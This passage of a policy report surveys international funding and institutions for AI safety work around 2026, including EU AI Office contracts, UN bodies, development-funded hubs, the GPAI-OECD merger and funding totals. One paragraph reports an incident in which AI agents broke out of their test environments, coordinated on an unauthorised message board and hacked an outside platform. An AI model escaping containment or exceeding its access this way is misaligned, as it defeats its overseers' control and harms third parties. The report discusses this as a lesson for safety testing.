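| 2–3 February 2026 | FAR.AI and SecureBio announce their award |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models begins |
| End of 2028 | The Technopolis contract ends |

The dates only partly support the usual complaint that EU procedures are too slow for AI. The Commission took about five months from the deadline to start the work. The Alignment Project, which was meant to be nimble, took just over five months from its own deadline to announce its grants. The stages before and after were slower. At least two months passed between the first announcement and the July notice, and once the work started, the contractors had about seven months to prepare tests before enforcement began. Neither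 FAR.AI nor Technopolis gave a date for its first finished test, and because the new tools are private, outsiders may never learn when they were ready.

Horizon Europe is slower. Its rules set a target of telling applicants the result within five months of the deadline and signing grants within eight. If a call closes in October, a team may sign in June, spend the summer hiring and publish its first results a year later. By then, the models it planned to study will be almost two years old. The delay does little harm to research on mathematical guarantees, which don't depend on a particular model, but it is a serious problem for a project that measures how today's chatbots behave.

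The AI Office contracts handle this better because officials can order a new test when a new model appears, without going through another tender. Officials should learn from the regular briefings when they need one. The plan will work only if enough of the budget is left for requests that nobody foresaw in 2025.

The Commission can run a faster competition when it wants to. It launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge in February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU selects EUROPA consortium to build multilingual frontier AI model*, and announced the winner about four months later, on 19 June, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). The winning group, led by the Italian company Domyn, will build an open model in all 24 official EU languages. The project is meant to make Europe's AI more capable rather than safer. However, choosing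 one winner is simpler than filling six lots, and the group still has to build the model.

### Expertise inside the Commission

Officials have to interpret any test that a contractor supplies. After revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, Virkkunen was asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Agence Europe reported her answer that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. In July 2026, EU Careers (2026) advertised posts for people who would build benchmarks and run evaluations themselves, and investigate possible breaches of the Act.

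The Commission already does some of this research in-house. Its Joint Research Centre worked with the AI Office on six reports on assessing general-purpose models, covering their computing power, capability, behaviour, reach and risks. The reports informed the Commission's guidelines on which providers have duties under the Act. Staff from both bodies also published a paper in *Science* on keeping AI risk evaluations proportionate, which grew out of a workshop in April 2025, according to the European Commission (2026). The paper gives its authors' personal views.

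A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, including two researchers from ELLIS Institute Tübingen, can alert the AI Office to systemic risks and advise it on how to test for them (ELLIS Institute Tübingen, 2026). The panel gives the Office technical advice that doesn't depend on its contractors.

Independence is also an issue for the evaluators that companies hire under the code of practice. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop, planned for July, on how qualified and independent these evaluators should be. Independence is a concern for the Office's own contractors too, because few organisations can test a model for dangerous biology or hacking capabilities, and those that can may have developers as clients.

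In July 2026 the Commission announced that it would help set up an EU "evaluation capacity" to strengthen outside assessment of AI models and support the AI Office's work as a regulator (European Commission, 2026). According to the accompanying factsheet, a call will establish this capacity, which is meant to nurture "homegrown expertise" (European Commission, 2026). The Commission also plans secure environments for testing models' cybersecurity uses in 2027. If the new call takes as long as the 2025 tender, about eight months will pass between its announcement and the start of work.

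## United Nations bodies, regional networks and development funders

The European Union has a budget to buy safety tests. The United Nations includes far more countries, but its new AI bodies assess evidence and hold meetings, and its proposed fund would mainly help poorer countries build and use AI. Specialised agencies and affiliated centres do most of the technical work connected with the UN. British and Canadian development money supports a separate group of research hubs.

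### The UN's scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews others' research, much as the UN's climate panel does, and gives no research grants. It has 40 members from every region of the world, with Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs, and first met in March 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres told the members that an earlier UN advisory body had worked on policy and that their task was scientific, according to the UN's *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*.

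The UN scientific panel finished a preliminary report in three months and released it on 1 July 2026. It covers seven fields, including AI science, the economy, child safety and reliability, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation* reports that the first full assessment is due in 2027.

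The panel warned that policymakers need evidence before they act, but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. For example, a government that waits for proof that a model helps criminals attack hospitals could get that proof only after an attack. Bengio added that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. That is a strong argument for funding alignment research, but the panel can only make that argument to others because it cannot fund the research itself.

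The panel can at least publish quickly. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes a brief on AI agents that the panel issued in September. The brief covered an incident in July, when agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments, coordinated on an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Test designers can use such an account while the failure is still recent, but they have to develop the safeguards themselves.

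Tony Oweke used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he argues that scientific panels lose authority when they fail to balance independence with political legitimacy. The UN panel's lack of grant money helps protect its independence, because members can't direct funds to their own laboratories, but they can still influence which problems other funders think are urgent. Bengio also advises the Alignment Project and founded one of its grantees, so it would help if the panel published its members' interests alongside its research recommendations.

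### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus. It is a yearly meeting on civilian AI only, open to every government and to companies, researchers and campaigners. The first meeting, on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 countries, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026).

Before the meeting, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group that put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). This difference matters for funding because governments decide what UN money pays for.

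The statements in Geneva showed a similar pattern. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, did not mention human rights, and neither did Japan or Türkiye. EJIL: Talk! found that the theme most likely to produce commitments was access to AI and the ability to set conditions on that access.

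*Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the meeting closed with a call for an inclusive and collaborative system of global governance, and that participants asked for a move from abstract ethics to concrete measures. These were calls for action rather than grants. Guterres also proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge. He pointed out that regulators test toys and medicines before children use them (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). The pledge is a policy tool, but if it led companies to test chatbots for harm to children, those tests would count as technical mitigation.

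The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, in a less friendly atmosphere. In September 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international discussion of AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". On 25 November a General Assembly committee approved a resolution affirming the UN's role in discussing non-military AI, but only by 79 votes to 57, and the United States and the EU objected. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN, gives 47 abstentions, while *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, gives 42.

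Russia drafted the resolution, which opposes the concentration of AI in a few countries and companies and calls for wider access for developing countries. The full General Assembly was due to consider it in December. Even if the Assembly adopts it, the resolution will not oblige any country to pay for safety research. The vote could make it harder to raise money for the UN's proposed AI fund, since many of the richest potential donors were on the losing side.

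### The proposed fund for AI capacity

A UN advisory body recommended a global AI fund in September 2024. In July 2025, a report by the Secretary-General on voluntary financing (UN, 2025) set out how such a fund could work. Governments and philanthropists would pay into a common budget, overseen by a steering committee of donors, UN bodies and recipients. Independent technical panels would assess proposals. Like the Alignment Project, the fund would pool contributions, but on a far larger scale, with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion.

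The report divides countries into five tiers. Countries in tier 0 have little computing power, few specialists and usually no national AI strategy, while those in tier 4 can train their own large models. The fund would concentrate on tier 0 and help some of those countries reach tier 1 within two to four years. To reach tier 1, a country needs a minimum of skills, computing, data and models, as well as a national strategy and international partners. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN members and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

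The UN also considered less common ways to raise the money. Technology platforms could donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of their transactions, so a company that handled $100 billion a year would give between $10 million and $50 million. Another option is modelled on the bonds that pay for vaccines. Donor countries would make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, and investors would buy bonds backed by those pledges. The fund could spend the proceeds immediately, and the donors' later payments would go to the bondholders. The fund would be more secure than the Alignment Project, because a new government could not easily cancel an old pledge, but the donors would have to pay the interest.

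So far, the figures are fundraising targets rather than donors' pledges, budgets or money paid to the people doing the work. UN India reports that Guterres named a target of $3 billion at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. In July the president of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, said that the fund would not be set up before September and that it was too early to discuss figures, according to Donmez.

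The UN's *Objective 5.9*, a page that tracks progress on the fund, marks its first milestone, submitting the financing report, as "completed". This does not mean that the fund has received any money.

The fund's stated purposes do not include technical safety research. In a later speech, Guterres listed safety standards among the gaps between rich and poor countries, so the fund might support some work on them. The computers and specialists it paid for could also test AI systems. But the financing report's example milestones are a minimum of computing power, a number of trained professionals and a national strategy, and a country could meet all three without testing a model for dangerous behaviour.

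The UN's existing Digital Cooperation Fund covers digital cooperation in general, so its budget would be a poor measure of spending on AI risks. The fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2025) lists five participating UN organisations, including the UN Development Programme and the UN University.

### Technical work at the ITU and UNESCO's affiliated centres

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, does more technical work than the new AI bodies. It coordinates standards work with two other organisations, ISO and IEC, on methods for showing where images and videos come from and whether someone has altered them. Its AI Skills Coalition, which has 50 partners, offers training, which falls outside the definition of technical mitigation.

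One such method uses digital signatures. A camera calculates a short code from a photograph and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. If someone adds a weapon to the picture, the code changes and the check fails. This is more reliable than guessing from the picture whether it is fake. But a missing signature proves very little, because screenshots of genuine photographs and most photographs already online don't have one.

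Standards like these count as technical mitigation because they set out a method. The ITU can produce them without a large research budget because companies, governments and universities contribute their experts' time. Their benefit depends on whether camera makers and social media platforms adopt them and keep the signatures attached.

UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, mostly helps governments with AI ethics and training. Several research centres, called "category 2" centres, carry its name but are legally separate from it. Their host countries usually pay for them, as with the GPAI centres. Slovenia hosts the International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence (IRCAI) in Ljubljana, and Saudi Arabia hosts a centre for AI research and ethics in Riyadh.

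In March 2024, IRCAI and UNESCO published a safety test that measured gender bias in language models, including OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2. The researchers first measured which words the models associated with men's and women's names. They then had the models complete sentences about people, such as "a gay person is", and examined the results. They also asked for stories about people of different sexes and cultures and compared the characters' jobs.

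One model put women in domestic roles four times as often as men. Llama 2 gave negative endings to about 70 per cent of the sentences about gay people, and GPT-2 to about 60 per cent. In the stories, men tended to have more varied and prestigious jobs, while women were often servants or cooks. The two open models were the most biased, although their openness made it easier for outsiders to find and correct the bias.

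A small team could repeat this test without special access to a company's systems, which makes it a good example for countries with modest laboratories to follow. Its main limit is that it measures what a model writes in an artificial exercise, so a recruiter would still need to know whether the same bias appears when the model ranks real applicants. The method is likely to stay useful for longer than the results. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and Llama 2 from 2023, so the percentages are a poor guide to the models people use in 2026.

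### New bodies in Asia, Africa and Paris

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). The founding members include Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Indonesia and Laos. The agreement commits the organisation to AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). That wording would allow safety research but doesn't require any.

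The next day, Chinese President Xi Jinping made a more specific offer of 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars for developing countries, and said China wanted to work with the African Union, the Arab League and the South-East Asian group ASEAN, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). He also called for keeping AI under human control. China is providing the training places separately from the new organisation's budget. The closing statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026), where Xi spoke, also gives "prominence" to capacity-building.

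ASEAN's leaders backed a regional AI safety network at their summit in Kuala Lumpur in October 2025. Their declaration gives the network a political mandate, but it still needs testers and computers. Singapore, which has led or co-led all three of the international Network's joint exercises, could supply these sooner than most of its neighbours. It also plans to study privacy technology with other South-East Asian governments, which is closer to technical work than the declaration is.

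In early 2025 a summit in Rwanda resolved to create a $60 billion fund for AI across Africa. This is the largest figure for the continent, but also one of the least certain. The UN mentioned the fund a few months later and warned that many such announcements were preliminary and that some had no clear source of money. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024. It covers economic development and skills as well as risks, so a project that follows it isn't necessarily a safety project.

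Current AI supports AI in the public interest through open data, open-source tools and work on accountability. Governments, foundations and companies launched it at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 with $400 million in initial commitments and a target of $2.5 billion over five years. An open tool that checks hiring software for bias would count as technical mitigation, but an open dataset for building new health products would not.

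The table is current as of late 2026. It separates fundraising targets from pledges, neither of which measures spending.

| Body | What exists | Money | Technical mitigation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, a preliminary report and a brief on agents | No grants | No: it reviews other people's research |
| Global Dialogue | A yearly meeting with two co-chairs | No grants | No: discussion |
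| UN fund for AI capacity | A financing proposal | Target of $3 billion | Not among its stated purposes |
| ITU | A permanent agency with staff and published standards | Its own budget, plus experts' time | Partly: standards for AI-made media |
| IRCAI | A research centre with published tests | Mainly national | Partly: bias tests |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | An agreement with 29 founding members | No amount announced at the signing | Too early to tell |
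| ASEAN AI safety network | A leaders' declaration | Likely to depend on members | Planned, but too early to judge |
| African AI fund | A summit resolution | $60 billion announced | Mainly economic development |
| Current AI | An organisation with its own staff | $400 million committed; target of $2.5 billion | Possibly in part |

The smallest amounts of funding in this field may have produced the most technical work. IRCAI's bias tests, for example, needed only researchers, some computing and existing models.

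### British and Canadian development money

Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), which also contributes to CEIMIA, runs a programme called AI for Development (AI4D) with Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO). It started in 2020 as an African programme and expanded to Asia in its second phase, which began in 2024. Its stated aim is for experts in developing countries to find their own solutions to development problems and reduce the risks of AI, so its scope is broader than AI safety.

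Its clearest investment in AI safety is a hub at the University of Cape Town. The university launched the hub with the Global Center on AI Governance on 28 September 2025, according to UCT News' *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*. The hub is the twelfth AI4D laboratory in sub-Saharan Africa and the first to concentrate on policy and governance, according to IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI*. Neither IDRC nor the British government gave a budget when they announced the hub.

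The hub's supporters describe its work differently. The UK government says the hub will study and reduce safety and security risks. The Global Center on AI Governance's *African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* lists research, training and influence on policy. AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) describes a mission centred on African perspectives on AI safety. The most technical plan, reported by westmidlands.news, is to develop tools that detect risks in African languages.

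A tool of this kind might detect scam messages in isiXhosa, a South African language. Researchers would collect real messages, ask native speakers to label the scams, then train a classifier on most of the messages and test it on the rest. Like any classifier, the tool would miss some scams and flag some legitimate messages. The researchers would also need messages that mix isiXhosa with English, as many people do, because a tool trained only on textbook isiXhosa could do much worse in practice.

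The hub's announcements describe plans, so the value of its tools is not yet known. Some technical safety research in Cape Town also depends on other donors. Jonathan Shock, one of the hub's lead researchers, is connected with a fellowship on cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can work well with one another and with people. According to Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, the organisers had money for six fellows, which they thought were too few to benefit from one another's company, and asked for donations to pay for more. The fellowship's funding is separate from the hub's spending, but the request for donations suggests that local researchers could use more money for technical work.

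Britain also announced the AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact at about the same time. The alliance has £2.75 million, including £1 million from the FCDO, according to Engineering News' *UK backs new AI initiatives in Africa to promote safe, inclusive innovation*. Its other supporters are IDRC, Google.org and the philanthropic organisation Community Jameel. IDRC puts the total at more than C$5 million, which is roughly the same amount. The alliance is also part of a wider $7.5 million collaboration with Google.org. These three figures overlap, so adding them together would count some of the money three times.

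The alliance will pay for experiments that show which AI tools work in Africa and Asia. In a typical experiment, researchers might give a diagnostic app to 100 clinics chosen at random and compare their patients with those of 100 clinics without it. If the clinics with the app missed more cases of pneumonia, the health ministry could withdraw it. A trial like this can find harm that a laboratory test would miss, so it may contribute to mitigation. But the alliance mainly wants to find out whether AI products help people. J-PAL, the research network helping to run it, describes the alliance's aim as the evidence-based use of AI for social good.

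### Whether capacity counts as safety

One reason to count capacity is that countries need it to find faults in AI systems. Song Haitao, a member of the UN panel who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, told the Geneva meeting that countries in the Global South generally lack the capacity to assess AI systems, audit their safety and set standards. *国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (王 and 陈, 2026) reports that he also thought AI agents had widened the gap. Song credited China with helping to close it, which is a reason for some caution about his proposed solution, but the problem he describes is real, because a ministry with no testers has to trust the company that sells it a model.

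Leading speech-recognition systems had an error rate below 6 per cent in English and above 60 per cent in Yoruba, a language spoken mainly in Nigeria, according to figures in Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind*. If an emergency service used such a system to transcribe calls in Yoruba, a ten-word call for help would contain about six errors. A safety filter that checked the transcript for threats could work perfectly and still miss one because the relevant words had been transcribed wrongly. Someone who spoke only English could test the filter without noticing the problem.

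The Network's multilingual tests led to a similar conclusion, since automated judges made many mistakes that native speakers caught. This part of safety testing therefore requires reviewers who speak the language, and they need training, computers and access to the models. If a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Zulu, a criminal in London can get the answer with a translation program, so rich countries also have a selfish reason to help.

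The objection to this reasoning is that almost anything can count as AI safety. Connectivity, electricity and computer science degrees all eventually help a country test AI, but they also help it do many other things. A donor could relabel its existing education budget and claim to have increased spending on safety. Governments have an incentive to accept this, since they put capacity first in the Geneva consultations and safety is popular with everyone else.

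Counting capacity-building money as safety funding would make the totals misleading, and a parliament that thought it had already paid for safety might refuse a request to fund actual tests. More capacity can also increase some risks, because the same computers and skills let people build and use powerful models. The UN presents its proposed fund mainly as a way to spread the benefits of AI and create new markets.

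Donors could deal with much of this by publishing what each part of a grant pays for. Suppose a university receives €10 million for "AI safety" and spends €5 million on computers, €2 million on general AI courses, €2 million on a speech dataset and €1 million on testing whether chatbots give dangerous medical advice in local languages. Only the last €1 million clearly pays for technical mitigation. If the tests use a fifth of the computers' time, it would be fair to add a fifth of their cost, another €1 million. The dataset could count too if the researchers used it to find or correct harmful errors.

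On this basis, the capacity argument justifies paying for local testers and their equipment, but not counting a whole development programme as safety spending. The other €8 million or so might be an excellent investment, and a country with unreliable electricity may reasonably want it before a test for deceptive AI. Its government should be able to ask for that money without calling it safety spending.

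## Where the mandates overlap and how the work is divided

Clearer grant labels would make it easier to see which bodies are doing the same job. The table compares the main bodies as they stood in late 2026.

| Body | Members or backers | Source of money | Who decides | Main stage of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI, run with the OECD | 46 countries and the EU | OECD core budget, plus fees from other members | The members, by consensus | Setting priorities |
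| GPAI centres | Canada, France and Japan as hosts | National funding and project sponsors | Each centre and its government | Tools for use |
| Alignment Project | Britain, Canada, Australia, companies and private funders | Voluntary pledges | A panel at Britain's AISI, with scores from individual funders | Basic research |
| The Network | Nine countries and the European Commission | Members' own staff and computing | Each member for itself | Testing |
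| Horizon Europe | EU states and associated countries | EU budget and associated countries' payments | The Commission, following expert scores | Basic research and tools for use |
| EU AI Office | The EU | Mainly the Digital Europe programme | The Commission | Testing |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from every region | No money for grants | The experts | Setting priorities |
| ITU | Governments, with companies and universities taking part | Its own budget and experts' time | Members, through its standards work | Tools for use |
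| AI4D | Canada and Britain | Development budgets | IDRC and the FCDO | Tools for use |

Governments agreed on some of these divisions in advance. The AI Act assigns the AI Office to examine companies' models, and GPAI's members settled in 2024 which work may carry the partnership's name. Canada also deliberately split its national programme. According to *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024), CIFAR builds up a research community across the country, while the National Research Council works on government priorities such as cybersecurity.

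Other divisions arose without anyone deciding on them, including the one that left basic research to the Alignment Project and testing to the Network. The Network's founders planned both joint research and joint tests, but they had no common budget for grants, whereas they could run tests with their own staff. Only three of the Network's ten members later backed the Alignment Project.

The bodies overlap most visibly in reviewing the science. The UN panel published its preliminary report in the same year as the second International AI Safety Report, which also reviews the evidence on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* notes that more than 100 experts guided the safety report, and that the UN was among the organisations that nominated them. Some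 of the same people are probably reviewing the same papers for both bodies. The two reviews aren't interchangeable, though, because the UN panel also covers the economy and child safety and answers to a much larger group of countries.

The Network, the GPAI centres and the hub in Cape Town also work on languages other than English. This overlap is wasteful only if they don't share their work. For example, a team testing a chatbot in Kiswahili could start from the prompts the Network has already translated.

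### Merging GPAI with the OECD's AI work

The best-documented attempt to remove duplication is the merger of GPAI with the OECD's own AI policy work. The OECD had been running a separate secretariat in Paris for each. Of the 44 countries in the merged partnership, 38 already belonged to the OECD. Science|Business' *Franco-Canadian GPAI and OECD announce ‘integrated partnership’* (2024) lists the six that had been in GPAI only: India, Serbia, Argentina, Brazil, Singapore and Senegal.

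The change came about because the agreement between Canada, France and the OECD on hosting GPAI's secretariat expired in December 2023. GPAI's members spent that year trying to negotiate a new one but failed, and GPAI did not explain why in its concept note. They extended the old arrangement to 30 June 2024 and set up a working group, initially of 18 members, which met five times between January and May.

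On 7 March, the group put two options to GPAI's Executive Council. GPAI could keep its structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or it could form a joint partnership with the OECD under the GPAI name. Moving out would have preserved GPAI's independence, but the members would have had to find a new host, and two organisations would have gone on doing similar work. The council chose the joint partnership the same day. It approved the final text on 26 June and gave ministers two days to comment, with silence counting as approval.

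The merger combined GPAI's four expert groups with six OECD groups, which covered data and privacy, risk and accountability, AI incidents, possible futures, computing and climate, and an index of AI. Judging by their names, both sides had a group on data, and GPAI's work on responsible AI overlapped somewhat with the OECD's on risk. The OECD had no counterpart to GPAI's group on the future of work. Much of the groups' work was therefore complementary, and the secretariat had to check the combined list for gaps as well as duplication.

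Members that don't pay into the OECD's core budget now owe €20,000 a year, down from the €54,000 that GPAI's members contributed before. For the six countries outside the OECD, this would reduce the combined annual total from €324,000 to €120,000. The lower fee doesn't prove that the work costs less, because the €204,000 difference had to come from either savings or other contributors. GPAI expected a single secretariat to save money, but it also planned to fund that secretariat mainly from the OECD's core budget, so OECD members may have covered part of the difference.

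The lower fee was also meant to attract poorer countries, but by 2026 the partnership had grown only from 44 to 46 members. Besides paying the fee, a candidate has to commit to the OECD's principles on AI, and since the members admit newcomers by consensus, any one of them can block an application.

The merger was only partial. The three centres kept their national funding, and OECD officials told Science|Business that the centres' governments would also continue to decide their roles. Projects outside the official programme kept their own affiliated brand. The country that chairs the ministerial council still pays for its meeting. The AI safety institutes, which were about to form their own network, took no part in the merger.

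*Advancing human-centric AI (2025)*, an account of the Tokyo workshop on the OECD's website, says the two organisations had the same purpose but worked separately, and welcomes the change. This is encouraging, but the account comes from people inside the partnership. Comparing staff and spending before and after the change would show whether it produced real savings.

### One Canadian contribution, announced several times

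Canada's federal government funded work in the Alignment Project through CIFAR, under the Canadian AI Safety Institute. In its 2024 budget the government set aside C$50 million over five years for AI safety, which became the institute's initial budget, according to Law360's *Canada launches new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. That November it agreed to give CIFAR C$27 million for a research programme under the institute. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* dates the agreement from 8 November 2024 to 31 March 2029. CIFAR used the programme to support its four projects in the Alignment Project.

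| Date | Announcement | Amount (C$) | New money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Federal funding for AI safety | 50 million | Yes |
| November 2024 | Research programme at CIFAR | 27 million | No: apparently part of the 50 million |
| July 2025 | Canada joins the Alignment Project | 1 million | No: part of CIFAR's programme |
| February 2026 | CIFAR names four projects | 1 million | No: the same million |

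The four announcements add up to C$79 million, but Canada had committed C$50 million, only 2 per cent of which was for the Alignment Project.

The last C$1 million is especially easy to count three times, because the Government of Canada (2025) announced it in July 2025, CIFAR announced it again in February 2026, and the Alignment Project presumably includes it in its own total. On the day of CIFAR's announcement, Amii (2026), the AI institute in Edmonton, also publicised grants to two of its researchers. These grants, worth C$330,000 in the first year, fund two of the same four projects.

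The Alignment Project's other figures are also easy to misread. The £27 million announced in February 2026 includes the roughly £15 million from the launch, so adding the two to get £42 million would count the launch money twice. The £27 million also includes OpenAI's $7.5 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The abbreviation CAISI can mislead too, because the Canadian institute and its American counterpart both use it.

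### A cautious total

A total of international funding for technical mitigation should count each sum once, at the point closest to the researchers, and leave out fundraising targets, national programmes and training. The table does this for the bodies that have published usable amounts. It converts dollars at the rates implied by OpenAI's grant and Canada's announcement, and assumes €1.15 to the pound.

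| Item | Lower figure (£ million) | Upper figure (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| AI Office's safety contracts | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| Privacy demonstration paid for by Singapore | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| CEIMIA projects that might qualify | 0 | 0.9 |
| Synthetic content research promised in 2024, without USAID's share | 0 | 5.4 |
| Total | 35.7 | 42.2 |

The result is about £36 million to £42 million, or $48 million to $57 million. These are commitments spread over several years, and researchers have not yet received all of the money. The Alignment Project's share also includes contributions from companies and philanthropists.

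The true figure is almost certainly higher, mainly because Horizon Europe doesn't separate safety research from other work on AI. Two €5 million Horizon grants for clear safety work would push the total past the top of the range. The figure also omits the staff time that governments lend to joint tests. But even a total twice as large would be small compared with some private funding.

In July 2026, the American philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving committed $160 million, about three times the international total, to Resolution, a non-profit that does alignment research. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. Pirate Wires (2026) reports that Resolution was founded the month before, and that Coefficient's chief executive called the grant the funder's largest yet for technical safety.

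Resolution says that six weeks passed between its first conversation with Coefficient and confirmation of the grant. The Alignment Project took much longer, but it had to compare hundreds of applications, while Coefficient was considering one organisation. A private funder can also put a very large sum behind one team, which a government would find hard to defend. But if Resolution's approach turns out to be wrong, much of the money will have been spent on one mistake. Resolution plans to pass a small part of it on to other researchers.

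International bodies are more likely to matter for doing what a private donor can't than for the size of their budgets. They could, for example, obtain legal access to models or get governments to accept one another's tests.

### How the bodies coordinate

The simplest way to coordinate is to attend another body's meetings as an observer. Business groups, trade unions, civil society groups and the three centres observe GPAI's Plenary, and UNESCO could keep its observer status after the merger. Observers may hear about a planned project early enough to avoid repeating it, although their organisations don't have to change their plans.

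People who serve on several bodies connect them more closely. Besides his two international reviews, Bengio advises the Alignment Project and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. When Canada set up its research programme, it used the international report he was leading as its first guide to priorities. Cyrus Hodes, who co-led the GPAI centre's map of AI risks, also contributed to the Singapore Consensus. So did people from FAR.AI and SaferAI, which are working together on the AI Office's tests for biological and chemical dangers.

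These people can spot duplication that no formal agreement would catch. But when several bodies reach the same conclusion after consulting some of the same experts, their agreement may look more independent than it is. An organisation that helps to write a list of priorities also has a financial interest in it, since it may later apply for money to work on them. Publishing advisers' other roles would help, as it would at the Alignment Project.

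Britain's AISI coordinates the Network and runs the Alignment Project, so its staff can turn a weakness found in joint tests into a research question. For instance, a future funding call could ask for more reliable automated judges. The drawback is that both bodies depend on one government. When Britain abolished AISI's parent department, responsibility for both had to move at the same time.

### The Singapore Consensus as a shared list

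A common list of research priorities lets funders divide the work without giving up control of their money. Singapore has organised two such lists. *Strengthening global AI Safety* describes the 2025 edition as the shared priorities of more than 100 experts from 11 countries.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* started from the International AI Safety Report and other lists of research problems. A draft went to a 14-member steering committee and to everyone attending a meeting in Singapore on 18 and 19 May 2026, and was revised over several rounds of comments. This method is good at finding what many researchers can accept but less good at ranking problems, because those whose problems rank low may object.

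The contributors include staff of the British, Korean and Japanese safety institutes, the EU's AI Office, Inria and the UN Development Programme. People from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and Shanghai AI Lab also took part. Chinese participation is valuable because China belongs to neither GPAI nor the Network. However, all the contributors spoke for themselves, so their agreement doesn't commit their employers. None came from the American government's centre.

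The 2026 edition gives more weight to society's ability to withstand failures, after growing misuse showed that prevention was not enough. For policymakers, it sorts the priorities by type of harm and adds references to the relevant technical sections. A companion report on AI agents sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

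Funders could use those references to label their grants. LawZero's Scientist AI would fit under using systems without goals of their own as guardrails for agents. The AI Office's contract on loss of control would fit under risk assessment, and the ITU's work on the origin of images under monitoring. With enough labels, a funder could see where money was concentrated and where there was none.

Such a map would probably show a gap in preparing for attacks that get through. The Consensus recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that a criminal with dangerous instructions from an AI model still can't buy the materials. It also recommends faster ways to repair software after AI systems find flaws in it. Neither task is among the stated aims of the Alignment Project or the Network, and the AI Office's contracts are for measuring dangers rather than defending against them. A government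 with a modest budget might do more good by funding these defenses than by adding another alignment grant. The Consensus provides no money, so someone would still have to volunteer to fund the work.

### One central body or several

Some researchers want governments to go further and work through a joint institution. Ho and colleagues' proposed AI Safety Project, the laboratory modelled on CERN, is the clearest example. They still divided the work, assigning scientific consensus, safety standards and wider access to AI to three other institutions.

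The argument for a joint laboratory starts from cost. Countries paid for CERN's accelerators together because none could easily have built them alone. The comparison holds for experiments on the largest models, which need far more computing than an average Alignment Project grant could buy. The comparison is weaker for theory. Resolution wants a great deal of computing for AI-assisted reasoning and for small and medium-sized experiments, but it plans no large training runs, and many of the Alignment Project's mathematicians and economists need even less computing.

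Another premise is that researchers make faster progress when they work together. Resolution makes this argument for its own approach, which is to gather a critical mass of researchers in closely connected teams so that they can keep pace with companies. Bringing researchers together this way may leave fewer safety researchers inside those companies, as Ho and colleagues warned. Resolution will help test both ideas. If it clearly outperforms scattered academic grants, the case for a joint laboratory will be stronger, although high salaries and a secure budget could explain part of the difference.

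Supporters' weakest premise is probably that a laboratory backed by many governments would get better access to advanced models. CERN owns its accelerator, but the most capable AI models belong to companies, which have to protect them from theft. A company might be more nervous about giving access to a laboratory with staff from 40 countries than to a single national institute. Most of the models in the Network's joint tests were available for anyone to download. The AI Office has a legal right to request access, but that right comes from EU law, not from the number of governments involved.

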